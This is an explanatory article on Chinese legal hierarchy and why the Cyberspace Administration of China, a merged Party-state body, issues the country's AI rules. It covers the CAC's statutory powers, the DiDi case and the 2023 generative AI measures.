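# Why China's AI rules come from the Cyberspace Administration and not from national statutes

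## Who can make binding rules in China

China's national legislature has not passed a general statute on artificial intelligence (AI), although official plans have mentioned one since 2023. Companies that build or offer AI in China must still follow many binding rules. Most come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator, which usually issues them together with ministries. These rules cover particular uses of AI, such as recommendation algorithms, synthetic video and voices, and chatbots.

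In Chinese legal usage, "law" (法律) refers only to texts that the national legislature has passed. A regulator's rule ranks lower. It can bind a company just as a law can, but it cannot create a crime or a new type of licence, and it can introduce only small fines of its own. How much the CAC and the ministries can do about AI therefore depends on which higher-ranking texts they can rely on.

### From the constitution down to standards

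The *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018) gives the state's legislative power to the National People's Congress (NPC) and its Standing Committee. The NPC has nearly 3,000 deputies and meets once a year for about ten days. The Standing Committee, with 175 members, acts as the legislature for the rest of the year. It passes the vast majority of national laws, according to the *FAQs* of NPC Observer, a website that follows the two bodies. The full NPC passes the "basic" laws on crime, civil matters and state institutions.

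The State Council, China's cabinet, ranks below the legislature. It heads the ministries and issues administrative regulations. Ministries and similar bodies issue departmental rules. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which governs how all these texts are made, ranks laws above administrative regulations and administrative regulations above rules. Normative documents (official opinions, notices and guidelines) and technical standards rank below rules.

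| Text | Who issues it | Procedure and usual time | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | NPC, by a two-thirds vote | No regular timetable | Divides power among state bodies and overrides every other text |
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Usually three readings, over 6–14 months, after drafting that can take years | Can create crimes, detention, licences and any fine |
| Administrative regulation | State Council; the premier signs | No set number of readings and no timetable in the Legislation Law | Carries out laws and covers the State Council's own field; can create licences and most penalties |
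| Departmental rule | Ministry or similar body; its head signs | Decision at a ministerial meeting; no timetable in the Legislation Law | Fills in higher texts; can add only minor penalties of its own |
| Normative document | Government bodies at all levels | No procedure in the Legislation Law | Steers conduct; cannot create penalties or licences |
| Standard | Standards authorities and ministries | Varies | Voluntary unless a law or rule makes it compulsory |

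Standards rank at the bottom, but a company that follows a recommended standard may gain a presumption of compliance, or at least favourable evidence in a lawsuit, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*. These Chinese legal scholars also sorted the country's AI rules by rank. They found that, as of late 2024, China had no law or administrative regulation specifically on AI, though two administrative regulations, on network data security and on the protection of minors online, overlapped heavily with the subject. The three national texts specifically on AI were all departmental rules from the CAC, whose place in the ranking is disputed because it is also a Communist Party office.

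### What each level may regulate

Article 11 of the Legislation Law lists the matters that only a statute can govern, including crimes and their punishment, restrictions on personal freedom, the expropriation of private property, the basic civil system, and the basic economic, financial and foreign-trade systems. AI is not on the list, so Article 11 does not require China to regulate it by statute. Some AI rules would still need a statute because they fall under a listed matter. A new criminal offence of releasing a dangerous model would need one. A wholly new scheme of civil liability for AI probably would too, though lawyers could argue about what the "basic civil system" covers.

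Where no law yet exists on a reserved matter, the NPC or its Standing Committee may authorise the State Council to regulate part of it first, normally for no more than five years. This authorisation cannot cover crimes, personal freedom or the judicial system.

Outside the reserved matters, the State Council has considerable freedom to make rules. Under Article 72 it may issue administrative regulations to carry out laws, and it may also regulate matters within its administrative powers under Article 89 of the constitution. It could therefore issue an AI regulation without waiting for an AI law, as long as it avoided the reserved matters and did not contradict existing statutes.

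Ministries have no independent area of rulemaking. Article 91 allows them to make departmental rules only to carry out laws or the State Council's regulations, decisions and orders. The limit that matters most for AI is that, without a basis in one of those higher texts, a rule may not reduce the rights of citizens or organisations, add to their obligations, or expand the issuing department's powers. A ministry therefore needs such a basis to impose new duties on companies, even in response to a new danger.

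The limit does constrain regulators, but the government can loosen it without going to the legislature, because a State Council decision or order also counts as a basis. Many older statutes also contain broad duties that a regulator can read as covering new technology. Much of the legal argument about Chinese AI rules is about how broadly regulators can interpret those duties.

Under Article 92, when a matter falls to two or more departments, they must either ask the State Council for an administrative regulation or issue a rule jointly. AI services involve telecommunications, policing, education, broadcasting and other fields, which partly explains why departments issue so many AI rules jointly.

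The job of keeping ministries within these limits falls mostly to the executive branch itself. Ministries must file their rules with the State Council within 30 days of promulgation, and the State Council may change or annul any rule it finds inappropriate. It also settles conflicts between rules, since all departmental rules have equal rank. The Standing Committee can annul the State Council's regulations but not ministries' rules. In *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, Zhao (2026), the committee's chairman, told the NPC that the committee had reviewed 2,218 documents filed with it during 2025. The categories Zhao named do not include departmental rules.

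### The limits on fines and licences

The NPC Standing Committee's *Administrative Penalty Law of China* (2021) lists the penalties that officials can impose without a criminal trial. They range from warnings and public criticism to fines, confiscation, loss of licences, orders to suspend or close a business, and detention. A law can create any of these penalties, and an administrative regulation can create any that does not restrict personal freedom. Departmental rules are much more limited. If a law or administrative regulation already punishes the conduct, a departmental rule may only add details within the kinds and range of penalty already set. If no such law or regulation exists, the rule may create a warning, public criticism or a fine up to a limit set by the State Council.

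The State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice on carrying out the penalty law, sets that low ceiling at 100,000 yuan (roughly 14,000 US dollars), or 200,000 yuan where the matter concerns citizens' life and health or financial security and harm has resulted. In every case, the fine may not exceed what laws and administrative regulations impose for similar violations. A ministry needs the State Council's approval to exceed the ceiling. The notice also forbids drafters to disguise a penalty as some other administrative measure.

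Rules often set fines well below the maximum allowed. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *国家市场监督管理总局关于废止和修改部分部门规章的决定* (2025) revised 16 of the agency's rules, including its rule on online trading. If no law or administrative regulation provides a penalty, a platform that fails to offer customers an easy way to cancel an automatic renewal now faces an order to fix this and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan.

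The ceiling on fines in departmental rules applies only where no higher text covers the violation. When a rule fills in the details of a statute that carries fines in the millions, the regulator can apply the statute's fines. This gives every ministry a strong reason, apart from Article 91, to tie its rules to an existing law.

The limits on licensing are harder for ministries to avoid, because a ministry cannot create a licence. The NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Licensing* (2019) defines a licence as permission to carry out a specific activity, which an authority grants after examining an application. A law can create a licence. Where no law exists, an administrative regulation can create one, as can a State Council decision when necessary. Even a provincial government can, under certain conditions, introduce a temporary licence for a year.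 A ministry's rules may say how an existing licence works in practice, but they may not add another licence, or conditions that conflict with the higher-ranking law or regulation.

### An example: a ministry and an AI developer

A hypothetical ministry, worried about powerful AI models, wants to require developers to run safety tests before release and get a permit for any training run above a certain size. It also wants to fine violators 5 million yuan. No law or State Council text mentions such models.

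The tests are a new obligation, so the ministry needs a legal basis for them. If a statute already requires network operators to keep their systems secure, the ministry can argue that this duty includes testing models, and then specify which tests it expects. The argument weakens as the tests move further from the statute's wording. A duty of data security easily covers a test for leaked personal data, but a test of whether a model will resist being switched off is much harder to justify on that basis.

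The ministry cannot create the permit. It might require developers to register their training runs instead, if it had a legal basis for doing so. But if developers could not begin a run without registering it, and officials could refuse the registration, the scheme would closely resemble a licence. The CAC's filing system for algorithms and AI services raises the same problem.

The ministry could set a fine of 5 million yuan only if a higher-ranking law or regulation already provides for it for the same conduct, or if the State Council approves the larger sum. On its own authority, it could set a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangered life, health or financial security and had already caused harm. The requirement of prior harm fits poorly with a rule meant to prevent accidents, and either amount is trivial for a large AI company. The ministry could order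 the company to correct the violation, but it could not create a power to suspend the company's business as a penalty.

If the State Council issued the same plan as an administrative regulation, most of these obstacles would disappear. The regulation could impose the tests and, if no law covered the matter, create the permit and the multi-million fine. It could also add suspension of business as a penalty. Only detention and prison would still require a law. A regulator short of powers therefore gains more when its rule is replaced by an administrative regulation than when that regulation is replaced by a law.

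### How a law comes about

A bill usually starts as an entry in a legislative plan. The NPC Standing Committee adopts one plan for each five-year term and a more detailed one each year, and can add projects along the way. *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), the plan for 2026, lists 15 bills for continued deliberation and 19 for a first reading. AI appears only among the preparatory projects, which come later in the plan.

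Each project has a lead drafter, often an agency of the State Council, so the ministry that would enforce a law may well write its first version. In other cases, the lead drafter is a special committee of the NPC or the Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's professional staff of more than 200. Drafting can take years and involves repeated rounds of comment from government bodies and private organisations. The procedure sets no binding deadline for the lead drafter.

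Once a bill is on the Standing Committee's agenda, the Legislation Law normally requires three readings, each at a separate session. The sponsor explains the bill at the first reading. The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee revises every bill between sessions and reports its changes at the second and third readings. The public normally gets at least 30 days to comment on a draft. Two readings are enough if the parties broadly agree. One is enough in an emergency, or for a narrow bill or an amendment on which they agree. The bill then needs a majority of all Standing Committee members. The president promulgates it, which NPC Observer notes is a formality because the president has no veto.

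Bills that went through the normal three readings in the 2018–2023 term took about ten months on average from first reading to passage, according to NPC Observer's count of 51 bills. Most of that time falls between the first and second readings, because the committee's internal rules generally require the sides to settle the main issues by the second. If serious disagreement holds up a bill for two years, the committee's leadership may end deliberation on it.

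The most important bills go on to the full NPC. The 2023 amendment of the Legislation Law took this path, according to NPC Observer's page on the bill's history, *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China*. The Legislative Affairs Commission was the principal drafter. The Standing Committee held its second reading in late December 2022, the public had until 28 January to comment, and the NPC passed the amendment on 13 March by 2,924 votes to 12, with 11 abstentions.

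The legislature is busy but passes few new statutes. In 2025, by Zhao's figures, the Standing Committee deliberated 40 drafts and adopted 24: six new laws, 14 revised laws, one legal interpretation and three decisions. *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (冀, 2026), carried by the state broadcaster CCTV, reports figures for the State Council from a May 2026 briefing by Wu Zeng, the vice-minister of justice. During the five-year plan for 2021–2025, the State Council sent 60 bills to the Standing Committee and made or revised administrative regulations 165 times, or about 33 times a year. More than 600 such regulations are in force. Comprehensive AI legislation was still being researched, and Wu said the government would speed up that work.

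Judging by these numbers, an administrative regulation seems a harder shortcut than it would from the Legislation Law alone. The thirty-three regulations a year, including revisions, have to cover every field of government, and each needs the State Council's attention. A departmental rule needs only a decision at the ministry's own meeting and its head's signature, or several signatures if the rule is joint.

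### Does it matter which body acts, if the Party decides?

One may object that if the Communist Party leadership settles important questions and the legislature confirms them, the choice between a law and a rule is only a formality.

Article 3 of the Legislation Law puts legislation under the Party's leadership. A 2014 decision of the Party's Central Committee went further by requiring that legislation on important policy go to the central Party leaders to "discuss and decide", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *After the Fourth Plenum*. The NPC Standing Committee's plan for 2026 describes the five-year legislative plan as approved by the Party's central leadership. It also commits the committee to seek that leadership's instructions on major legislative matters and on major problems that arise. Wei (2022) observes in *Deconstructing the 2022 NPC* that by the time a bill reaches the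 full NPC, the leadership has already given instructions on the key provisions and little room for substantial change remains.

The full NPC has never rejected anything on its agenda, and NPC Observer considers "rubber stamp" a fair description of it. The Standing Committee has voted down one bill in its history, an amendment to the Highway Law, and has shelved four others indefinitely, most recently in 2017. China Daily's *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026) gives the official view that deliberation is an exercise in democracy, collective wisdom and consensus.

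That account seems partly right, at least below the level of high politics. Bills do change between readings. The 2016 law on foreign non-governmental organisations was much milder than its earlier drafts, probably after heated argument behind closed doors. But according to NPC Observer, the Standing Committee probably no longer pushes back against the Party leadership as it sometimes did before Xi Jinping took office in 2012, and is unlikely to depart from any decision the leadership has made.

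Choosing a law over a departmental rule changes the legal force of the result, the penalties behind it and the time it takes far more than it changes who has the final say. Party leaders who want a prison term for some misuse of AI still need a law, because no court or ministry can impose one under a departmental rule. If they want a licence for training large models, they need at least a State Council decision. If they want something in force within months and can accept existing penalties, a departmental rule is enough. The choice also affects who is heard before the decision. A bill spends most of a year or longer in front of other ministries, legislators, companies and the public, and any agency that stands to lose powers to the drafter has several chances to slow it down.

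## What the Cyberspace Administration is and which statutes empower it

The CAC began as a small office, the State Internet Information Office, which the State Council's General Office created in May 2011 inside the government's press office, the State Council Information Office. The press office was the government name of a Communist Party body, the External Propaganda Office. The new office was to coordinate the agencies that managed online news, removed unwanted content and punished websites for violations. Its first director also ran the press office and was a deputy head of the Party's Central Propaganda Department. Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese administrative law, traces this history in *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

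The CAC still uses the 2011 office's Chinese name, but its place in the state has changed so much that lawyers disagree about whether it is part of the government.

### From a government office to a Party one

In February 2014 a new Party leading group on cybersecurity and "informatisation" (the spread of digital technology through the economy and government) held its first meeting. Xi Jinping chaired the group, and its vice-chairs were Li Keqiang, then premier, and Liu Yunshan, the Party's senior propaganda official. The State Internet Information Office merged with the group's office. That August, the State Council authorised the reorganised body to manage online content and enforce the rules on it, and it took the English name Cyberspace Administration of China.

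This authorisation still matters because the CAC has cited it as the basis for some of its rules and penalties. At first, the new regulator struggled to rein in better-resourced agencies such as the Central Propaganda Department and the Ministry of Public Security, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

On 21 March 2018 the Party announced a large reorganisation that turned the leading group into a permanent body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The next day, the State Council published a notice on its own structure. The notice mentioned the CAC under the heading for State Council offices, but without the bullet point that marked the State Council's own units. According to the notice, the CAC and the commission's office were one institution with two names, which belonged among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee rather than the State Council.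 The same staff therefore appear to work under both a state name and a Party name.

The CAC was one of many bodies that changed in this way. The Chinese legal scholar Yang (2020), in *New Changes and Developments of the Administrative System in Mainland China*, treats 2018 as a turning point. Reformers had concentrated on separating Party and government until then, but afterwards they merged the two, in some cases by turning administrative bodies into Party ones. Yang argues that administrative law has to adapt its theory of who counts as an administrative authority.

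Outsiders know little about the commission. A report on a conference in April 2018 named Xi as the commission's chair, with Li Keqiang and the Party theorist Wang Huning as vice-chairs. By August 2022, Horsley could find no public report of a commission meeting. The CAC did publish a list of about 30 people who attended a meeting in June 2022, but the list mixed the commission's members with those of another Party body. The commission does have a formal role in at least one published rule, the Cybersecurity Review Measures, which govern national security reviews of technology. They put the commission in charge of the process and require its approval at the end.

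The CAC uses its state name when it issues rules, fines companies or meets foreign officials, but its website puts the Party name first. Its leaders received their state posts through the State Council's normal procedure, but only after their Party posts were announced. The director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department, according to Lingua Sinica's profile of the agency, *Cyberspace Administration of China*. The CAC also controls several technical bodies. The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) lists among them the national domain-name registry, the computer emergency response team and TC260, which writes cybersecurity standards.

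### What three statutes allow it to do

The CAC's broader powers come from the Cybersecurity Law, which the NPC Standing Committee passed in November 2016 by 154 votes to none, with one abstention. The law confirmed the CAC's authority over online content by treating undesirable content as a cybersecurity risk, as The Diplomat explains, and gave the CAC authority in new fields. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law followed in 2021. The table lists the main powers under all three laws. Article numbers for the Cybersecurity Law refer to the version amended in 2025, as translated in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

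| Statute | What the CAC may do | Role of other bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Art. 9 | Coordinate cybersecurity work and its supervision | Telecoms regulators, police and others keep their own fields |
| Art. 25 | List the network equipment that needs certification or testing before sale | Joint with State Council departments |
| Art. 37 | Organise national security reviews of purchases by operators of critical infrastructure | Joint with State Council departments |
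| Art. 39 | Write the measures for assessing data that these operators send abroad | Joint with State Council departments |
| Art. 41 | Arrange spot checks and emergency drills for critical infrastructure | Coordinates with relevant departments |
| Art. 52 | Order network operators to delete prohibited information; have foreign sources blocked | Relevant departments hold the same power |
| Arts. 53 and 55 | Publish warnings and draw up emergency plans | Coordinates with relevant departments |
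| Data Security Law | Coordinate online data security; regulate exports of important data | Joint with State Council departments on exports |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Plan, coordinate and supervise the protection of personal information, including its transfer abroad | Other departments also enforce the law |

Most of these are powers to coordinate or to act jointly. The Cybersecurity Law lets the "relevant main oversight departments", not only the CAC, impose its main fines, so the agency that punishes a company may depend on the company's industry.

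Yuan (2025), in *中国における個人情報保護の監督体制に関する一考察*, finds several problems with how Chinese departments share the enforcement of personal information law. No independent body oversees the departments. They put off this part of their work, apply the law differently from one another, and leave some areas without a supervisor while overlapping in others.

The statutes also give the CAC less power to make rules than to coordinate. Article 39 directs the CAC and its partners to write measures, which gives those measures a clear legal basis. Horsley found it uncertain how far the CAC could make rules directly outside online content and cross-border data, and the CAC has varied its approach. In October 2021 the CAC alone published draft measures on sending data abroad, relying on the three statutes. A month later it published a draft national regulation to carry out the same statutes, but cited the State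 Council's legislative plan as its authority to lead the drafting.

### The 2025 amendment and its article on AI

The NPC Standing Committee first amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. The CAC had a large part in drafting the amendment. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a record of the bill, names two principal drafters: the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, which had been the principal drafter in 2016, and the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which is the CAC under its Party name.

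The Cyberspace Administration held a first public consultation in September 2022 and a second in March and April 2025. The Standing Committee then needed only two readings, in September and October. Even a partial amendment that the regulator helped write therefore took more than three years to pass after the first public draft.

AI was a small and late addition to the bill amending the Cybersecurity Law. *Regulating AI and Strengthening Legal Liability* (2025), from IP Helpdesk, an EU advice service for companies, counts four new articles, one of them on AI, and thirteen revised or merged ones. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, which draws on information from the NPC, reports that some Standing Committee members, local governments and members of the public had asked for the law to respond to AI's rapid spread. The committee members' request suggests that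 the drafters added the article between the bill's two readings.

The first of Article 20's two paragraphs commits the state to support basic AI research and the development of "key technologies such as algorithms", and to build infrastructure such as training data and computing power. It also commits the state to refine ethical standards for AI, step up "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision", and encourage the technology's use and sound growth. Under the second paragraph, the state supports new methods of managing cybersecurity and the use of AI to strengthen cybersecurity protection.

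The state is the subject of every clause in Article 20. The article does not require a company to test a model, report an accident or register a service, and none of the fines in Articles 61 to 69 is for breaching it. It does not define AI or name the agency that is to strengthen supervision. It also does not tell any agency to write measures, whereas Article 39 does so for data exports. When a statute calls for a specific supporting regulation, Article 66 of the Legislation Law normally gives the responsible body one year to produce it. Article 20 does not call for one, so that deadline does not apply.

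Commentators differ mainly in emphasis. *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, presents the article as a framework for AI safety and development. National Law Review's *CAC Issues Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law of China* (2025) calls its provisions "principle-based", which fits the text better, although the headline wrongly credits the amendment to the CAC. Zou Xuegeng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, defended the article in the Party newspaper Guangming Daily in September 2026 (translated in Cowhig 2026). He wrote that earlier rules on synthetic media and generative AI had already given equal weight to development and security, and that the amendment wrote this experience into statute.

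If Zou is right, the statute followed the regulator's rules and may in practice protect them. A company that argued that an AI rule had no basis in law would now have to deal with a statutory instruction to strengthen "security supervision". That instruction may not be enough, because under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a statement of what the state intends to do is weak ground for a specific duty on a company. The older provisions on network security, content and data remain a safer basis.

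The amendment's higher fines will probably affect AI companies more than Article 20 does. A company that runs an AI service online is a network operator, so it must keep logs, defend against attacks and plan for incidents. Under the old law, the maximum fine for neglecting these duties was 100,000 yuan, or 1 million yuan for an operator of critical infrastructure, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The maximum is now 2 million yuan if the neglect has severe consequences, such as a large data leak, and 10 million yuan (about 1.4 million dollars) if it has exceptionally severe ones, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. The Library of Congress treats the 10 million yuan maximum as applying to critical-infrastructure operators, but in CSET's translation the clause also covers other network operators. The managers responsible can also be fined up to 1 million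 yuan.

The law now also covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, whereas the old text covered only foreign attacks on China's critical infrastructure. If the consequences are grave, the new text allows sanctions such as freezing assets.

### How the CAC used its powers against DiDi

The penalties in the Cybersecurity Law are still small compared with the fine that the CAC imposed on DiDi Global, a Chinese ride-hailing company, in its best-known case. DiDi raised 4.4 billion dollars by selling shares in New York at the end of June 2021. On 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of DiDi, the first it had ever launched, and stopped the company from registering new users during the review. It soon ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps for collecting personal information illegally.

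The legal basis for the review was doubtful. Chinese law did not require DiDi to obtain approval for the share sale. The review rules then in force concerned purchases of products and services that might endanger cybersecurity, and DiDi did not appear to have made such a purchase. On 10 July, eight days into the review, the CAC published a draft revision of those rules that would require certain companies holding personal information on more than a million people to pass a review before listing abroad. The CAC had written the original rules with other agencies, but it issued this draft alone.

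DiDi's review also exceeded the time limits, taking more than a year. The rules allowed 45 days for an ordinary review and up to three and a half months for a contested one, and the revision extended the longer period to five months. In July 2022 the CAC fined DiDi 1.2 billion dollars for breaking the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

The old Cybersecurity Law capped fines for neglecting security duties at 1 million yuan, so those fines cannot account for such a sum. The Personal Information Protection Law can, because it permits fines of up to 5% of a company's turnover in the previous year. But that law took effect in November 2021, and the Data Security Law in September 2021, both after the review had begun. Chinese statutes normally do not apply retroactively. The fine may well have covered only what DiDi did after those dates, or conduct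 that continued past them, but outsiders cannot check because the CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds. The CAC published a short statement and a set of questions and answers, in which it listed many violations but did not explain why the review had started.

Horsley suspects that politics mattered more than data security. DiDi may have angered the CAC by going ahead with the sale after the regulator asked it to wait. This is an inference from the timing and the secrecy. Party policy at the time called for closer scrutiny of data leaving the country, so the CAC was following an instruction of some kind, even where its legal authority was weak.

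The CAC did revise its review rules to cover foreign listings in this case, and it cited three statutes as grounds for the fine. But it made the revision after it had started the review, and secrecy kept outsiders from testing its reasons. The CAC disclosed even less about two other companies that it began to review shortly after DiDi. It announced no result for either, and the public learned of the outcome from the companies' brief statements.

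### Challenging the CAC's decisions

A company can normally contest a ministry's decision by requesting an administrative review or by suing. Horsley found these routes uncertain for the CAC. Its website offered only a channel for reporting breaches of Party discipline and a mailbox for writing to the director. Horsley found no lawsuit against the central CAC, and the few local cases were inconsistent. In 2019, a Harbin court held that the city's cyberspace office was not an administrative organ and could not be sued. In 2020, the local office in Shanghai appeared in court as a defendant, apparently without disputing that it could be sued.

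The CAC also withheld information that ministries normally publish, including its duties, staffing, budget and annual open-government report. The State Council has told the Central Propaganda Department that, in principle, merged bodies count as administrative organs when they independently perform statutory functions under their own names. Some merged bodies publish open-government reports, but the CAC did not.

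Horsley's criticism that the CAC had not revised its enforcement procedures after the legislature strengthened the Administrative Penalty Law in 2021 is now out of date, because the CAC published a draft of new procedures in September 2022. The draft, which Horsley translated for DigiChina as *Provisions on Procedures for Administrative Law Enforcement by Cyberspace Departments* (2022), required at least two officers to collect evidence, let companies ask for an officer with a conflict of interest to step aside, and obliged the CAC to tell companies of their right to a hearing before imposing certain penalties. It covered cybersecurity, data and personal information as well as online content.

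The CAC adopted the final version of its administrative law enforcement procedures in February 2023. They allow offices at county level and above to impose penalties, and they let several places count as the site of one violation, including a company's registered address and its server's location. WilmerHale's *China's CAC Promulgates Administrative Law Enforcement Procedures* (2023), a law firm's summary, warns that offices may conflict over jurisdiction. Although the CAC wrote its own rules on evidence and hearings, they make it behave more like a ministry.

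### Are the CAC's rules really departmental rules?

Since 2017 the CAC has labelled many of its texts departmental rules, which, unlike normative documents, can bind companies.

Horsley doubted in 2022 that the label was correct. Until 2023 the Legislation Law recognised as rule-makers only ministries and other cabinet-level departments, and agencies that had administrative functions and were directly under the State Council. A body that the State Council had placed under the Party's Central Committee did not clearly fit either group.

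Horsley also found evidence in the wording of statutes. They refer to the CAC and "State Council departments", where one would expect "other State Council departments" if the CAC were one of them. Statutes also usually refer to "laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules", but the Personal Information Protection Law refers to laws, administrative regulations and the provisions of the CAC. Horsley suggested that if those provisions were not departmental rules, they might be normative documents, internal Party regulations, or an early form of a new category. The State Supervision Commission, an anti-corruption body that also combines Party and state, had already gained its own type of regulation.

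The argument from wording is suggestive but not strong. The drafters of the personal information law may simply have wanted to give the CAC's provisions a role without doing the same for every other ministry's. But the distinction between the CAC and State Council departments remains in Articles 25, 37 and 39 of the Cybersecurity Law after the 2025 amendment, so it was not a momentary drafting error.

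In March 2023, seven months after Horsley's article, the legislature amended the Legislation Law. Article 91's list of rule-makers now ends with a third group, "bodies prescribed by law" (法律规定的机构) in the official English translation. Wang Chen (2023), a vice-chairman of the NPC Standing Committee, told the NPC that the change widened the range of bodies that could make departmental rules, in line with existing statutes and practical needs, but Wang did not name any of these bodies.

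*NPC 2023* (NPC Observer, 2023) gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, a Party body with only a nominal state identity, to which the Cryptography Law had already given rulemaking power. NPC Observer regards the change as "more than technical". It explicitly allows the Standing Committee to create new rule-makers and implicitly subjects them to the Legislation Law's limits on procedure and content.

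The case of the CAC looks much the same, but the phrase "prescribed by law" is open to some argument. If it means a body that a statute empowers to make rules, the CAC qualifies, at least for subjects such as data exports. If it means a body that a statute established, the CAC probably does not qualify, because the State Council and the Party created it by their own decisions. The cryptography example and Wang Chen's reference to existing statutes support the first reading. The amendment therefore seems to have settled most of the doubt about the CAC's standing as a rule-maker since March 2023. The basis of its earlier rules is less certain, unless one reads the amendment as confirming a power that statutes had already given.

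The State Council's draft revision of its regulation on the filing of rules moves in the same direction. It would count rules made by "bodies prescribed by law" as departmental rules and, for convenience, call all the bodies that make such rules "State Council departments". A Party body could then count as a State Council department for filing purposes, even though the State Council has placed it outside its own structure.

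Even a recognised rule-maker needs a legal basis for each rule. Wang Kewen (2024), in *法条授权行政立法的规范化*, distinguishes two ways in which the legislature delegates power. It can pass a separate decision, which the Legislation Law regulates strictly, or put a clause into an ordinary statute, which hardly anything regulates. Such clauses are numerous, and they make it hard to tell whether an agency is carrying out a law or creating new duties. Wang would allow them only where necessary, require them to be precise, and apply stricter standards to any that affect people's rights and obligations. Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law meets this test fairly well, since it names the subject of the measures and who is to write them. Article 20, on AI, does not delegate a specific power to any body.

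The CAC's texts are departmental rules, so the State Council, the premier's cabinet, also supervises them. It could formally strike down a CAC rule that went too far, but it would be overruling the office of a commission that Xi chairs and on which the premier was only a vice-chair in 2018.

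## The 2023 measures on generative AI

The CAC's main rule for chatbots and image generators is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which it issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. The CAC finished the text only three months after publishing a draft, and it softened or dropped several of the draft's strictest demands. It moved quickly partly because it could reuse procedures from two rules it had already written on related technologies.

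### The earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media

China's first binding rule on algorithms grew out of a dispute about news. ByteDance's app Toutiao used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader, and by 2017 the Communist Party saw such apps as a threat to its control over what people read. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows the rule from that dispute to its final text. In 2020, a magazine article about the dangerous algorithms that set food couriers' routes and delivery times caused a public outcry, and the drafters added protections for such workers. The finished rule, which does not use the term "artificial intelligence", also bans unreasonable price discrimination and lets users switch off recommendations.

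The second rule covers "deep synthesis", the use of AI to create or alter text, images, sound and video. Face-swap videos had drawn regulators' attention to deepfakes, and the technology company Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a milder term. Providers must label synthetic content, check users' requests and the system's output, and keep out "fake news".

| Rule | CAC's draft | Signed | In force | Bodies that signed with the CAC |
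|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | Industry and information technology; public security; market regulation |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | Industry and information technology; public security |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Development and reform; education; science and technology; industry and information technology; public security; broadcasting |

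The CAC published all three drafts alone and added the other signatories at the end. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes this as the CAC's usual method. The CAC gets an issue onto the Party leadership's agenda, writes the draft with help from experts at other ministries' think tanks, and then has those ministries co-sign. Co-signing wins the ministries' support and adds to the means of enforcement.

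The recommendation rule also created the algorithm registry, an online database run by the CAC. Developers must register algorithms that have "public opinion properties" or can mobilise people. The deep synthesis rule reused the registry and extended it to companies that supply the technology to others, as the law firm Han Kun (2026) explains in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC and its partners signed the deep synthesis rule. The rule formally covered most generative AI, including text, but according to Sheehan, CAC officials thought it inadequate. They had designed it for deepfakes, and the labels it required were less useful on a chatbot's answers than on fake videos. It also applied only to services provided over the internet, not to systems that ran offline.

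### From the April draft to the July text

The draft of 11 April 2023 contained requirements that no developer of language models could meet. Companies had to guarantee that their training data, collected from millions of websites, was true, accurate, objective and diverse. The models' output also had to be "true and accurate", although nobody knew how to stop language models from sometimes inventing facts. Scholars, companies and officials argued over the draft through workshops, academic articles and lobbying. According to Sheehan, their main concern was how to keep control of content without crushing a young industry.

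The CAC adopted the measures at an internal meeting on 23 May, six weeks after it published the draft, according to the order printed in the State Council's gazette. The six other bodies then agreed to the measures, and the heads of all seven signed the order, dated 10 July. The CAC published it three days later.

Cai Peng of the law firm Zhong Lun set the two versions side by side in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023). The main differences are these:

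| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Using the technology to serve the public in mainland China; research, development and use not offered to that public are excluded |
| Training data | Provider must be able to guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take "effective measures" to improve these qualities |
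| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the regulator |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | No such clause |
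| Security assessment | Every public service must apply to the CAC before launch | Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines where no statute sets a penalty | 10,000–100,000 yuan | None |

The CAC replaced a duty to achieve results on training data and accuracy with a duty to make an effort. Companies can comply with the new duty, but they cannot be sure in advance that the regulator will find their measures "effective", so the change also leaves officials a good deal of discretion.

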